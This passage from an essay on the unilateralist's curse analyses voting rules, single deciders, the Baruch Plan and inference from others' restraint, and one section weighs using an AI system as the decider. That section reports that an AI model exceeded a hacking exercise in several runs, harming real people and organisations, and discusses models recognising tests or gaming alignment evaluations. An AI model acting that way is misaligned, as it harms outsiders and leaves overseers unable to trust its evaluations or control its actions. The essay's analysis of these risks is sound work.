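They explained both results with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when little is at stake, and everyone allows for others' mistakes. Small departures from the predicted votes can change the verdicts greatly under unanimity, because all six people have to approve. If 48% of doubters approve instead of 65%, the rate of wrongful action falls from 19% to under 7%. If one in ten people with a favourable signal also objects by mistake, it falls to 5%.

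Under majority rule, mistakes instead increase wrongful action, from 7% to 11% if everyone votes against their own signal one time in ten. A modest amount of error is therefore enough to make unanimity the safer rule again. But mistaken objections also block good actions. With these error rates, a group that requires unanimity would miss nearly four in five of them, compared with one in three under majority rule. Later experiments by Ali and colleagues, also reviewed by Anderson and colleagues, showed the same imbalance. Their groups acquitted between 81% and 99% of innocent defendants but convicted only 27% to 47% of guilty ones.

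Anderson and colleagues' experiment used juries of twelve students, with signals that were right 75% of the time. Each student earned $4 for a correct verdict, $2 if the group acquitted a guilty defendant and nothing if it convicted an innocent one. When everyone voted at the same time under unanimity, only 19% of students whose signal pointed to innocence voted to convict, compared with the predicted 72%. Even among students whose signal pointed to guilt, 22% voted to acquit. None of the 60 jury votes ended in a conviction, although 21 of the defendants were guilty.

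Aversion to risk may explain part of this, since an acquittal guaranteed at least $2. Anderson and colleagues also doubt that people think about the decisive case when they can see only their own signals. Bidders who fall for the winner's curse similarly forget that their bid matters only if it is the highest. The theory may describe governments deciding about geoengineering and post-AGI powers better than it describes undergraduates, since the governments would have more time and better advice, and the post-AGI powers could presumably work out the equilibrium.

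### Straw polls and voting in turn

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument assumes that the voters can't talk to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that a little communication can make honest voting an equilibrium again. If all the jurors would want the same verdict given the same evidence, they have no reason to lie in a straw poll. The poll's result then gives them all the same information, and they can all vote for the option it favours. Coughlan found that unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule under these conditions.

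Coughlan also found that honest voting can be an equilibrium without a poll if a split jury leads to a mistrial. A vote to acquit can then either prevent a conviction when everyone else votes to convict or complete an acquittal when everyone else votes to acquit. The second case gives a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt a reason to vote honestly. Powers could get a similar effect by agreeing to reconsider a proposal after a split vote and to drop it only if all of them reject it.

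People mostly used the straw poll as Coughlan predicted. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' experiment, about 90% reported their signals truthfully in the poll, and when it wasn't tied, they followed its result 83% of the time. But in a group of six that needs unanimity, one person who doesn't follow the poll can still block the decision.

A yes-or-no poll also leaves out information. Duggan and Martinelli point out that one poll is enough when the signals themselves are yes or no, but not when they are graded. If the five powers held such a poll and all then voted with its majority, they would err 3.1% of the time, the same rate as under a majority vote. To get down to 1.3%, they would have to share their estimates. All of this depends on the powers wanting the same outcome, because a power that wants to stop the action regardless of the evidence has reason to report doubts it doesn't have.

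Voting in turn is another way to reveal information. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione (2000) showed that, in theory, it need not change anything. A strategic voter already assumes that all the others approve, because its vote matters only then, so it learns nothing new from seeing some of them approve.

In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the share of students who doubted the defendant's guilt but voted to convict under unanimity rose from 19% to 56% when the students voted one after another, each hearing the earlier votes. Most of the doubters seem to have been learning from those votes. They voted to convict 83% of the time when the earlier votes gave them good reason to think the defendant was guilty.

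When a conviction required unanimity, juries convicted 17 of 52 guilty defendants and 4 of 48 innocent ones. When it required ten votes out of twelve, they convicted 36 of 54 guilty defendants and 7 of 46 innocent ones. Lowering the requirement by two votes doubled the share of guilty defendants convicted but also led to a few more wrongful convictions.

In one of the four wrongful convictions under unanimity, all twelve students voted to convict, although eight of them had signals of innocence. The first four to vote were among those eight, and the other students followed them. If the powers vote in turn, a unanimous result may therefore reflect little more than the first few votes. A secret straw poll would avoid this, because everyone answers before seeing the result.

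Unanimity can also be a sign of pressure. *When consensus acquits* considers courts whose judges someone may have captured, for instance with bribes or threats. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when it is unanimous, so the best rule may be to acquit when every judge votes to convict, and to convict when at least one dissents. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had such a rule. Similarly, if the strongest of five very unequal powers can coerce the rest, four approvals and an objection might be better evidence that an action is safe than five approvals.

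### Sharing the blame

A high quota may also make people more willing to vote for something they know is wrong. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had people in groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. If enough of them voted yes, they split the money. When one vote was enough, 67% voted yes, compared with 73% when two votes were needed and 79% when all three were.

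Part of the reason could be that people who want the money would rather have someone else vote for it. If one vote is enough, they can vote no and still collect their share if another member votes yes. To rule this out, Feess and colleagues asked other participants how they would vote if their own vote decided the matter. The effect became stronger, with 49% voting yes when one vote was needed, 63% when two were needed and 78% when three were needed. The vote's consequences were certain, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument can't explain this. People seem to have felt less guilty when others had to agree.

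Feess and colleagues then separated two possible motives. They told participants how people in the earlier groups had voted, and in some groups random draws replaced the other two members' votes, so those members could no longer prevent the money from being taken. Raising the number of required votes from one to three increased the share voting yes by 27 percentage points when the others' votes counted and by 17 points when random draws replaced them. Some of the effect therefore came from sharing responsibility with people who could have stopped the money from being taken. The rest appears to have come from a wish to go along with the group, because participants were still more likely to vote yes when the other two had, even though those votes no longer counted.

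Splitting $1.50 online is very different from a government decision. The participants also knew they were taking money from a charity, whereas the actors in a unilateralist situation believe they are doing good. But an official with moral doubts about a risky project might likewise find it easier to approve if four other governments also had to approve it.

Even so, the higher quota protected the charity. At the voting rates from the first version of the experiment, a group of three would take the money 96% of the time if one yes vote were enough and 49% of the time if all three had to vote yes. The unanimity figure would have been 30% if people had voted yes no more often under that rule than when one vote was enough.

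## Delegation to a single decider

A group doesn't need to count votes if one member decides for everyone. The simplest version is Bostrom and colleagues' tallest-decides norm, under which the tallest member decides. Alphabetical order or a lottery would work as well as height, because any method of choosing the decider that is unrelated to optimism removes the curse. The group still errs as often as a single judge does, which is 15.9% of the time in the running example.

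That is still a considerable improvement. If good and bad actions are equally common, a group that always knew each action's true value would gain an average of 0.5 per proposal. Five powers that can each act alone gain 0.21, a single decider gains 0.34, and a majority vote gains 0.47. In Bostrom and colleagues' comparison, the tallest-decides norm did nearly as well as a more complicated method in which each actor calculates how much to raise its threshold for acting.

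The norm also requires very little communication. The powers don't have to meet, share evidence or reveal their estimates, as long as they all know who decides. If two of them each believe they are the decider, the risk of wrongful action rises to 29.2%. The risk is the same if four powers delegate to one of them and the fifth stays out, because two powers are again deciding independently.

### When an expert beats a vote

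An arbitrary decider wastes what the other members know, so a group might prefer to pick its best judge. The accuracy that judge needs depends on the vote they replace. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time is therefore less accurate than the majority vote, despite being more accurate than any single voter. The next table shows how accurate an expert has to be to match a majority vote.

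| Each voter is right | Three voters | Five voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 84.1% of the time | 93.2% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The bottom row shows the five powers from the running example. To beat a majority vote among them, an expert's estimates would need a standard deviation below about 0.54, compared with 1 for each power. That is roughly the precision of three and a half powers pooling their evidence.

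A single expert can more easily outperform a group whose members share mistakes. If five voters with 70% accuracy copy half of their judgements from a common source with the same accuracy, their majority is right only 75.2% of the time, so an expert with 80% accuracy should decide.

The group can also combine delegation with majority voting. Suppose one member, the expert, is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 70% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone. If the expert decides unless all four others disagree, the group is right 91.7% of the time. The expert's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1, which outweighs a 3–1 split among the others. Four independent opinions against the expert give odds of almost 30 to 1, enough to overrule the expert.

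All of this assumes the group can tell who the expert is. Suppose five judges are all right 70% of the time, and the group picks the one with the best record over ten past cases. There is a 55% chance that at least one of them was right nine or more times by luck. Choosing the judge with the best record risks the same error as acting on the highest estimate, because that record probably overstates the judge's ability. Longer records would help, but nobody has a long record of judging irreversible actions that affect the whole world.

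### Existing institutions and national law

A group may not need to choose a decider if an institution already has authority over the matter. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors defer to existing laws and customs when universal deference would lift the curse. People already accept many such institutions, but not a rule that picks the decider by height.

Bostrom and colleagues take their example of an informal custom from scientific publishing. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice. They think this may have helped. It would help most if the journals tended to reach the same decision, because an author rejected by one journal can try another, which leaves the most permissive journal to decide whether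 the paper is published.

National law has this weakness on a larger scale. A law that gives one regulator the final say can lift the curse within a country by making its laboratories and companies a single actor, but the most permissive country still decides for the others. Suppose a hundred laboratories, twenty in each of five countries, could each take an action worth −1. If all are free to act, at least one almost certainly will. If each country instead has a single regulator as accurate as one of the five powers, the risk falls to 57.8%, the same as at the start of the running example.

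Better national procedures reduce the risk further without removing it. If each of the five countries lets a panel of five such judges decide by majority, the risk that at least one country allows the action is 14.6%. With twenty countries, it is 47%. If the 25 judges from the five countries instead held one vote, they would approve a bad action only about three times in 100,000, because the vote would combine knowledge that separate decisions leave divided among the countries.

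### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a single decider for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

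Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. Giving the Authority a legal monopoly on dangerous work would also simplify inspection, because inspectors who found anyone else doing such work would not have to determine whether its purpose was peaceful.

Countries would face penalties for possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work or running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, however, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

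The plan drew on an earlier American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The Soviet Union answered Baruch five days later with a proposal that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws. Each government would have judged its own violations, which brings back the problem with national law.

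In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan would have limited the veto in the Security Council, but it went no further because the Soviet Union had that veto, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes could have been enough. One cause was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned the Soviet secrets and then withdrawn without losing much.

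Both governments also had little desire for the agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials saw little need to trade away a monopoly they expected to keep for years, though it ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

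Baruch's stand on the veto probably mattered less than he thought. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if a great power had broken the agreement, the only real penalty would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote.

Soviet officials also doubted that the Authority would be neutral. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised their delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". This fear was reasonable, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. An accurate decider would not have removed it, since an agency could estimate the consequences of every proposal perfectly and still favour the country that staffed it.

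The two governments were competing for security, so their dispute only loosely fits the model of well-meaning actors who make random errors. It is better evidence about how hard it is to set up a single decider than about how well one would decide. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and notes that the far weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

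Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI could be harder to put under such an agency than atomic energy was. Private companies do most AI development, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than progress in AI. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. A power that handed AI over to an agency might be giving up an advantage that would have kept growing.

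### What a single decider puts at risk

Powers that need a common decider must first agree on one, and because any of them can refuse, the appointment itself requires consensus. Even if delegation would benefit all five powers and each recognises this 84.1% of the time, all five agree only 42% of the time. Agreement is even less likely if each power also expects to do better under a decider of its own choosing.

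Nobody can outvote the decider once it is in place. The next table compares a single decider, chosen by lot, with unilateral action and a majority vote. In the second row, one of the five powers overestimates the value of every action by 1.5, as all five did in an earlier example. In the last row, each power has an independent 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants the action regardless of its value. The figures in that row are the chances that this person controls enough powers to force the action through.

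| Risk | Each power can act alone | Single decider | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful action, no bias | 57.8% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Wrongful action, one biased power | 84.5% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| At least one wrongful action in ten bad proposals | almost certain | 82.2% | 27.0% |
| Capture | 41.0% | 10.0% | 0.9% |

The 26.5% figure is an average over the lottery's possible outcomes. If the lottery selects the biased power, that power approves a bad action 69% of the time for as long as it remains the decider. Drawing a new decider for each proposal would spread that risk over time. The capture figures also understate the risk of using a single decider, because anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten a power would target the decider.

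When decisions are reversible, a group can discover such problems and respond. If a regulator approves several bad drugs, people notice the pattern, and the government can withdraw the drugs and replace the regulator. If the decision is whether to release something that no one can recall, the first serious mistake may be the first evidence of bias, and appointing someone else will not undo it.

A careful single decider can demand stronger evidence before acting, but it then misses more good actions than a group would. Suppose wrongful action is ten times as bad as wrongful inaction. A single power does best by acting only if its estimate is above about +1.15, in which case it takes 1.6% of bad actions and misses 56% of good ones. If four of the five powers must approve, the group takes 0.3% of bad actions and misses 18.1% of good ones. The case for a single decider is therefore weakest for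 irreversible actions, unless the decider knows far more than any one power or the powers cannot hold a vote.

### An AI system as the decider

An AI system might have that much more information. It could read all the evidence the powers were willing to give it, and if it averaged five honest estimates, it would err only 1.3% of the time. It could also answer quickly, which mattered to Baruch.

The system's greatest advantage over a human expert may be that people can test it before relying on it. Each power could try an identical copy on thousands of past and invented proposals, including ones designed to reveal favouritism towards a rival, and so build up a record that no human judge could match. If the tests were representative, about 95 error-free cases would show, with 95% confidence, that the system errs less often than a majority of the five powers. Showing that it approves fewer than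 one disastrous action in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases.

Those numbers mean little if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across most situations, where misalignment means having aims that conflict with those their developers intended. But it lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

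In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

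An AI system that decided for post-AGI powers would have to be extremely capable, so the main reason for METR's reassurance would not apply to it. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

There is also direct evidence that a leading AI model can exceed its authority while carrying out a task that people gave it, which is a serious fault in something meant to hold authority for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people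 and organisations. Breaking into a simulated network is very different from judging a geoengineering proposal, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an AI decider would go wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it trustworthy or taught it to do well on such tests, though better tests may come.

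A further difficulty for rival powers is that the best evidence about a system may be what its developer most wants to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A state would have at least as strong a reason to hide how it had built an AI decider, and Skobel'tsyn's objection would apply again, because the other powers would suspect that the system favoured whoever had trained it.

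Adding more copies of the system would not help, since copies share their mistakes and so count as one voter. Systems the powers had developed separately would be better, to the extent that their errors were independent.

The powers could instead give an AI system a veto without letting it approve anything alone. Suppose an action needs both a majority of the five powers and the consent of a system that errs 5% of the time, independently of them. The chance of wrongful action falls from 3.1% to about 0.16%, while the chance of wrongful inaction rises from 3.1% to about 8%. If the system were corrupt and consented to everything, the risk of wrongful action would rise only to 3.1%, provided the powers kept voting as carefully as before. A corrupt system could still block good actions, which would do grave harm if the status quo were dangerous, so the powers would need a way to remove it without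 its consent.

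## Inferring from the restraint of others

Votes, vetoes and appointed deciders all require some agreement beforehand. An actor that cannot reach the others can still protect the group by considering what their restraint would imply. If someone else goes ahead, the action happens whatever this actor does, so its choice settles the outcome only when everyone else holds back. In that case, the others presumably think less of the action, which is evidence against it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that each actor estimate the action's value on the assumption that its own choice is decisive, and go ahead only if that estimate is still positive. This makes actors more cautious, whereas the juror's similar reasoning under unanimity made doubters readier to approve.

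Auction theorists call the equivalent correction bid shading. Winning would mean that the other bidders' estimates were lower, so a rational bidder works out what the object would be worth in that case and bids below its own estimate accordingly.

### The best threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious an actor should be when the action's value V is itself uncertain. They give V a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good and bad actions are equally common. The errors are those of the running example. All N actors follow the same rule, which is to act if their estimate is above a threshold T. For an actor with estimate x, the probability of each possible value V in the decisive case is proportional to

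f(V) × f(x − V) × F(T − V)^(N − 1)

where f is the standard normal density and F has the same meaning as before. The first factor reflects how common such values are, and the second how well V fits the actor's own estimate. The third is the probability that all the other actors' estimates fall below T. At the best threshold, an actor whose estimate is exactly T expects the action to be worth zero.

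| Actors | Best threshold | Wrongful action (V = −1) | Wrongful inaction (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 5.9% | 2.6% |

Both kinds of error become rarer as the group grows. When ten actors follow their unadjusted estimates, they take a bad action 82.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% under this procedure.

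If the action can only be worth −1 or +1, as in the running example, the best threshold for five powers is almost the same, 1.14. An estimate of 1.14 gives odds of 9.8 to 1 that the action is good. Each of the other four powers stays below the threshold 55.6% of the time if the action is good and 98.4% of the time if it is bad. Taken alone, the restraint of all four gives odds of 9.8 to 1 that the action is bad, which exactly offsets the first power's evidence.

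With this threshold, the five powers take 7.8% of bad actions and miss 5.3% of good ones. They get most of the benefit of voting without communicating. Their average gain per proposal is 0.43, compared with 0.47 under a majority vote, 0.34 under a single decider and 0.21 if they follow their unadjusted estimates.

The benefit depends on how many powers reason this way. Suppose only one does, while the other four act on any positive estimate. If those four hold back, the odds are 791 to 1 that the action is bad, so the careful power should act only if its own estimate is above 3.34. Its estimate will almost never be that high if the action is bad, but the risk of wrongful action falls only to 49.9%, because the other four can still act.

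Actors with the same values have no reason to abandon the best shared threshold. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy identical actors can all follow without communicating is also an equilibrium. If one of N identical actors changes its strategy slightly, the effect is one Nth of the effect of everyone making the same change. A small change by everyone cannot improve on the best shared strategy, so a small change by one actor cannot either. Because the expected outcome is linear in each actor's strategy, a large change by one actor cannot help either. A threshold rule therefore needs no enforcement among well-meaning actors, whereas a vote may need someone to make the losers comply.

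### When actors have only a yes or a no

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay by Petersen, examines a simpler case in which each actor has only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of the action. Petersen uses Bostrom and colleagues' example of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Any one of the scientists can publish the discovery, which could help people defend against biological weapons or help someone build one. Petersen assumes that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, that wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding are equally bad, and that each scientist's impression is right with probability p.

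Suppose all n scientists simply follow their impressions. A scientist with a favourable impression is decisive only if the other n − 1 have unfavourable ones. The probability that publication would be good is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five scientists and p = 0.75, this is 3.6%. The scientist should therefore stay silent, so following one's own impression is not an equilibrium.

Everyone staying silent regardless of their impressions is not an equilibrium either. The others' silence would then carry no information, so a scientist with a favourable impression would be right to think publication 75% likely to be good, and to publish.

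In the equilibrium Petersen describes, scientists with unfavourable impressions stay silent and those with favourable ones publish with some probability a. As with doubtful jurors under unanimity, that probability has to leave them indifferent between their two options:

p × (1 − a × p)^(n − 1) = (1 − p) × (1 − a × (1 − p))^(n − 1)

The left side is the probability that this scientist has a favourable impression and nobody else publishes if publication is good, and the right side is the same probability if publication is bad. With fifteen scientists and p = 0.75, a is about 15%.

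Those fifteen publish a harmful paper 43% of the time and fail to publish a beneficial one 18% of the time. As the group grows, these rates approach 42% and 19%. If the fifteen had followed their impressions, they would have published the harmful paper 98.7% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen errs only 1.7% of the time in either direction, and votes by larger groups err less often.

A single scientist chosen by lot would err 25% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% at the equilibrium. Armstrong noted that giving actors different roles might improve on the best shared strategy, and here it does. Adding scientists to the equilibrium doesn't help much because each becomes more reluctant to publish. In a very large group, an average of about 1.6 scientists publish a beneficial paper and 0.55 publish a harmful one, so the outcome depends on a few random choices and most of the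 group's knowledge goes unused.

Rational behaviour only partly lifts the curse. A very large group in this equilibrium would publish about 62% of papers when only half are beneficial. Petersen concludes that rational unilateralists avoid the near-certainty of harm but are "still rather lousy".

The group decides much better when each power knows the size of its estimate as well as its sign. If the five powers in the running example knew only whether their estimates were positive, each would randomise, acting on a positive estimate 46% of the time, and the group would take 31.7% of bad actions and miss 8.5% of good ones. If each power instead acts only when its estimate exceeds a threshold, those rates fall to 7.8% and 5.3%, because the powers with the strongest evidence act. With randomising, a power with weak evidence may act while one with strong evidence does not.

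Whether a scientist should publish also depends on how bad each error is. If publishing a harmful paper is more than three times as bad as missing a beneficial one, an impression that is right 75% of the time never justifies publishing alone. All fifteen scientists then stay silent and lose every beneficial paper, even though a vote of nine to six in favour would give odds of 27 to 1 that publication was good. If missing a beneficial paper is much worse than publishing a harmful one, following one's own impression can be an equilibrium. With three scientists whose impressions are right 60% of the time, one favourable and two unfavourable impressions leave a 40% chance that publication is good, which is enough to justify publishing.

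### Watching others hold back

In these models, all actors decide at the same time, so each can only imagine that the others have held back. In practice, a country may see that several others have for years had the means to cool the planet and have not used them. How much the country can infer from their restraint depends on whether they have examined the case for acting.

If a power knows only that its own estimate is positive, the odds are 5.3 to 1 in favour of acting. If it also knows that the four others have examined the question and would have acted on any positive estimate, their silence shifts the odds to 791 to 1 against. If each has only a 50% chance of having examined it, the odds against fall to 6.4 to 1, and if each has a 10% chance, to 1.3 to 1. Silence therefore becomes stronger evidence as the others have more time to examine the question, but only if they are actually doing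 so.

*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studies US government auctions of offshore drilling rights. Oil companies employed scouts to see which rivals were surveying an area, but the scouts could not see which tracts those rivals had rejected. Some companies kept surveying tracts they had rejected, to hide which ones they wanted. Rival powers could mislead one another in the same way.

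Restraint can also have causes unrelated to the action's value for the world. A power may be unable to afford the action, or may fear retaliation. If it would have held back however good the action looked, its restraint is no evidence about whether the action is good.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet for yet another reason. Early in 1939, in Poland, he found that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons, and by February he realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom and colleagues add that he correctly assumed other physicists were doing similar experiments, and that some of them may have kept quiet for similar reasons. A physicist who inferred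 from their silence that the bomb would not work would have been wrong.

Rotblat could not rely on the silence of German scientists. He feared they lacked his scruples, and outsiders can hardly tell a secret bomb project from no project. After war broke out in September, he decided Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and began experiments in Liverpool. He joined the American project at Los Alamos in early 1944 and left at the end of that year, when he learned that the Germans had given up their project long before. Their restraint would have changed his decision, but he could not observe it. Post-AGI powers would face this problem with any action they could prepare in secret.

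Secrecy may also make actors wait longer. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models two players competing to be first to invest in a risky project that is worth the same to both. A player about to invest first knows that the rival has not invested, perhaps because the rival has privately found bad news. When findings are more likely to stay private, players therefore gather more evidence and invest later. This delay helps if the project is harmful, but is a problem when a good project is urgent.

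Long silences can mislead in the same way as unanimous votes cast in turn. Suppose the five powers consider an action one after another, each knowing only the sign of its own estimate and whether anyone has acted. If the first power stays silent, the others can infer that its estimate was negative. If the second power's estimate is positive, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that it acts. If the second power also stays silent, its estimate must have been negative too, so the third should hold back even if its own estimate is positive. The same is true of every later power, so the silence of a hundred powers would only be as strong evidence as two negative estimates, or odds of 28 to 1 against the action.

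A power with a graded estimate could break this silence if its evidence were strong enough. But *Sequential Fundraising and Mutual Insurance* (2020) finds a similar problem when investors decide in turn whether to support a project. Some investors leave the decision to others, so nobody can infer anything from their moves. All but a few may do this, however many investors there are, so even a large number of decisions may contain little information.

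### Priors, numbers and shared evidence

Actors could avoid much of this guesswork by telling one another what they believed. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely. If the five powers reached such agreement about the action's value, no power would be more optimistic than the others, so the decision would not fall to the most optimistic one.

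However, agreement would not guarantee that they had used all their evidence. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and are asked how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree, although they could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to most real disagreements, because people may find it as hard to share their probabilities honestly as to share their evidence, and they often start with different priors. Petersen replies that identical priors are sufficient but not necessary for the decisiveness argument. Someone with an unusual prior should still count others' restraint as evidence.

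Differing priors can still bring back part of the curse, because the most optimistic prior then has the influence that the most optimistic estimate had before. Suppose four powers in the running example believe, correctly, that good and bad actions are equally common, while the fifth believes that good ones are nine times as common. Even after allowing for the others' restraint, the fifth power will act on any estimate above about 0.04. The group's risk of wrongful action rises from 7.8% to about 20%.

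An actor also has to know roughly how many others could act. Suppose each of the five powers thinks there is a 50% chance that it is alone. The lack of action by others might then mean only that there are no others, and the best threshold under this belief falls from 1.14 to about 0.25. Since there are five powers, they take a bad action 43% of the time.

Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, found a related effect in auctions, where the winner's curse is worst for bids in the middle. Winning with a low bid suggests that there were few rivals, so it need not be bad news about the object's value. Winning with a very high bid isn't bad news either, because such a bid would win whatever the others knew. This assumes that the number of bidders doesn't depend on the object's value. Hendricks and colleagues point out that in oil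 auctions a shortage of rivals can itself be bad news, since companies may have stayed away after seeing poor survey results. A state with a rare technology should likewise ask whether others didn't develop it because they judged it harmful.

Actors who overlook shared evidence risk the opposite error, too much caution. If the four other powers have identical estimates because they all rely on the same assessment, their restraint should count as that of one actor, and the best threshold is 0.54, the same as for two actors. If all five powers wrongly assumed their estimates were independent and used a threshold of 1.14, they would miss 31% of good actions instead of about 10%.

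### Whether real bidders make the correction

The laboratory bidders described earlier mostly failed to allow for the winner's curse, but Hendricks and colleagues found that large oil companies did much better. They examined 1,260 offshore tracts that received bids between 1954 and 1970, focusing on the twelve companies and consortia that bid most often. They used drilling and production records up to 1991 to estimate what each tract was worth.

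The winner's curse was a danger in these auctions. The tracts companies won with a given bid were worth less on average than all the tracts on which companies had bid that amount. The gap averaged $2.7 million (in 1982 dollars) on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders and $6.1 million on tracts with more. Most large companies allowed for this. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of the average value of the tracts they won, and their profits were no lower than on the less competitive ones. Texaco was an exception, bidding more than its tracts were worth on average.

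The data ruled out a model in which companies ignored the fact that winning suggests an overestimate. On the more competitive tracts, most bids were close to the theoretical equilibrium. On the less competitive ones, companies tended to overestimate the tracts' value when they bid high. Companies appear to have corrected best for the winner's curse where it was strongest, which is encouraging for unilateralist situations with many actors.

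But these companies bid for hundreds of tracts, employed specialists and could learn from drilling results. Groups of them also shared the cost of the initial surveys, so each knew something about the evidence its rivals had. A government considering an irreversible action may get no practice.

How people form their estimates may matter as much as how cautiously they act on them. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary auctions, where bidders are unsure what an object is worth, with strategically equivalent auctions where they are unsure of a probability. People substantially overbid in the first but bid close to equilibrium in the second, mainly because they estimated the object's value differently, not because they bid differently given an estimate. Governments might reason better if they asked how likely an action is to be beneficial instead of how much it is worth,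 though nobody appears to have tested this on decisions like theirs.

AI advisers may not make the correction automatically either. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five language models in auctions with three bidders. When each bidder knew what the object was worth to it, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini deviated from the theoretical benchmark by at most 1.4%. When the object had the same unknown value for everyone and the highest bidder paid its own bid, GPT-5-mini deviated by 30%, compared with 48% for people and 54% to 60% for the other four models. Much stronger models have since appeared and may do better, but GPT-5-mini's results suggest that skill at one kind of strategic reasoning need not carry over to inferring what others know.

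## The principle of conformity and its critics

Few actors will work out the best correction for themselves, so a norm they could follow without doing the mathematics would be useful. Bostrom and colleagues propose one, the principle of conformity, for anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation". Under this principle, actors should become less likely to act alone, or to block an initiative alone, by enough that the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone did the same.

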